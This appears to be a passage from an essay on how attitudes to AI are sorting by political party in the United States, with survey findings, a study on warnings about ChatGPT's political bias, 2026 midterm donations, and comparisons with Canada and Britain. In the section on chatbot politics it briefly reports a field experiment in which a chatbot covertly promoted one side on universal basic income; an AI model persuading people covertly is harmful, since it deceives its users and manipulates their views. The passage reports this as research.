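The clearest policy differences are between people who expect AI to help workers and people who expect it to replace them. Those who expect replacement are significantly more likely to support automation taxes, heavy regulation of AI and restrictions on immigration. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that those who expect AI to help prefer policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining and spending on education.

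The Substituters' list includes a tax on robots, which Democrats are more likely to propose, and limits on immigration, which Republicans are more likely to propose. A politician from either party could therefore use half of the list to appeal to the same translator who fears losing work. This helps explain how which party is more worried could change even if people's fears about work stayed much the same.

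Borwein, Magistro and colleagues found that these beliefs already aligned with party preferences and thought politicians could easily exploit the beliefs. But they ran their survey when Republicans were still the more concerned party on Pew's question, so the alignment may have changed since. Magistro has begun a two-year project to track it.

Partisans might also differ because they have different experience of the software. Bloom and Makridis tested this with Gallup's surveys of American workers. In early 2026, 30.1 per cent of Democrats and 25 per cent of Republicans used AI frequently at work. A gap like this could arise without any party difference in attitude. Suppose, for example, that 40 per cent of graduates and 15 per cent of other workers use AI often, whatever their party. If 60 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans are graduates, then 30 per cent of Democrats and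 25 per cent of Republicans will be frequent users.

The party gap in AI use lost statistical significance once Bloom and Makridis compared workers with the same education. When they also compared people in the same occupations and industries, Republicans were slightly more likely to use AI. The small party gap in fear of losing one's job, which opened in 2026, did not disappear in the same way.

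### A warning about the chatbot's politics

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tests whether people discount arguments from a source they think belongs to the other party. In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one of these beliefs for three rounds with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making anything up.

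Before the conversation, one group saw no warning and another read that AI systems may have biases in general. A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth group read the same warning plus true facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read that Altman once compared Trump to Hitler and donated $200,000 towards Joe Biden's re-election, and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund and saw him with Trump.

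Without a warning, people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points with the warning about training data, and by 0.86 when the warning also included the facts about Altman. The longer warning reduced the chatbot's persuasiveness by 28 per cent (margin of error 16 to 40 per cent) and the shorter one by 23 per cent. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent.

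The general warning about bias made almost no difference. People discounted the chatbot when they thought it was against them. This effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans or between strong and weak partisans. It also persisted when the participant's own party usually rejects the mistaken belief. For instance, a Republican who liked rent control could become harder to talk out of it after hearing that the chatbot was left-wing, although Republicans usually oppose rent control.

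Transcripts suggest that the warned participants stayed engaged. Those who saw the fullest warning wrote more and argued back more. People should question a persuasive machine, but here the questioning often protected beliefs that the evidence contradicts.

These findings have limits. Participants had one short conversation with one model, GPT-4.1, in an online survey, and the chatbot still persuaded many of them after every warning. Persuasion in ordinary use may also be much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a chatbot covertly promoted one side on universal basic income and hardly changed its users' opinions. The researchers expect even smaller effects on a more polarised issue. This should reassure people who fear that a biased chatbot will quietly convert voters in either party.

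### Packages, motives and badges

Once the parties have taken sides, people often adopt opinions about AI as a package. Wanting illustrators to be paid for training data, opposing a new data centre and thinking that chatbots lean right are logically unconnected views, but in a debate divided by party, someone who expresses the first may get replies to the other two. The dispute over training data still doesn't follow party lines closely, since stronger copyright has critics on both left and right.

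Legislators can deliberately tie AI policy to a party. The Republican senator Marsha Blackburn put forward a large AI bill called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, as the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* describes. The name is an acronym for a long phrase about innovation and state laws, but it also includes the president's name. If Ma and Miles's findings on trade carry over, the name could win over some Republicans and reduce Democratic support before anyone reads the bill.

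Attacks on motives also become more common, and they can be accurate but irrelevant. Altman gave money to both Trump's inaugural fund and Democrats, so DiGiuseppe and Robison could present him as an enemy of either party without inventing anything. Neither donation has any bearing on whether rent control increases the supply of flats. Dismissing all complaints about AI firms as talk of a "broligarchy", or all worries about bias as "woke", is just as irrelevant.

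Motives matter when we have to rely on somebody's word. If OpenAI reports that its chatbot is unbiased and nobody else can check the test, it is reasonable to ask whom the company wants to please. There is much less reason to consider motives when the evidence is open, as with payroll records or a published set of test questions.

Using AI can itself signal a person's politics. In early 2026 left-wing organisers started QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. DiGiuseppe and Robison connect the campaign with political donations by AI companies and their executives. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given $25 million to a group that supports Trump.

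A boycott is a reasonable way to object to how a company spends its money, but a colleague's subscription is a poor guide to their party. On Bloom and Makridis's figures, if the two parties had equal numbers of workers, about 55 per cent of frequent users would be Democrats and 45 per cent Republicans. Guessing that a frequent user is a Democrat would then be right only slightly more often than a coin toss, and QuitGPT's supporters would guess the opposite. YouGov (2026) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI, so many Democrats evidently use software they don't trust.

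### The 2026 midterm campaign

AI was a newly prominent issue in the congressional elections of November 2026, but candidates did not divide clearly along party lines. The law firm WilmerHale (2026) notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Voters can share these concerns without associating AI with the opposing party.

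Leaders also sent mixed signals. The Miami Herald describes how Trump began with light regulation to help American companies beat China, then reportedly considered government oversight of new models. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, courted companies that wanted to build data centres in the state, then called on them to supply their own energy or pay for new generation. In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted against a proposal to restrict the states' power to regulate AI. Tech Brew links the mixed signals among Republicans to a growing split between the party's populists and its allies in Silicon Valley.

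Industry money also went to both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light regulation, drew support from Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First Action, which favours stronger safeguards, received $20 million from Anthropic. Both groups backed candidates from both parties. Donors who want a law passed have good reason to do this, because a bill that only one party supports can fail after the next election.

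The donations may still encourage sorting by party, because voters notice some gifts more than others. A cheque to a president's own campaign group is clearly partisan, but few people will follow a committee that supports a Republican in one district and a Democrat in another.

Democrats won both houses of Congress. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer (2026), a publication about AI policy, judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. These results are weak evidence of whether the money worked, because groups choose which races to enter and a strong year for one party helps many of its weak candidates win. But Democrats will now write the bills and Trump will decide whether to sign them, and a public dispute between them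 would give voters much clearer party cues than they have had.

### Outside the United States

In other countries, the main division over AI often isn't between parties. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians mostly expected AI to help workers and preferred long-term policies, while the constituents were more likely to expect it to replace workers and wanted protection from immediate harm. Differences in characteristics such as education did not explain the gap. Politicians were more sceptical about the economic benefits in places that had already seen a lot of automation.

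Politicians in all parties can disagree with the public, which creates an opportunity for anyone who promises to stand up for ordinary workers against every party. The same opportunity exists in the United States, but the two main parties are already competing for it.

British politicians have switched sides on training data, much as American voters have on AI in general, but the British switch depended on which party was in office. A Conservative government proposed a broad copyright exception for text and data mining in 2022 and dropped it after creators objected. The Labour government later proposed a narrower exception. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, then led the Lords' campaign for disclosure about training data, and Conservative and Liberal Democrat peers voted with her against the government.

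This happens because ministers of either party want investment from AI companies, while the opposition has no investment to lose. Public worry about AI is also rising in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, so a party that leaves office may find it easy to take the illustrators' side.
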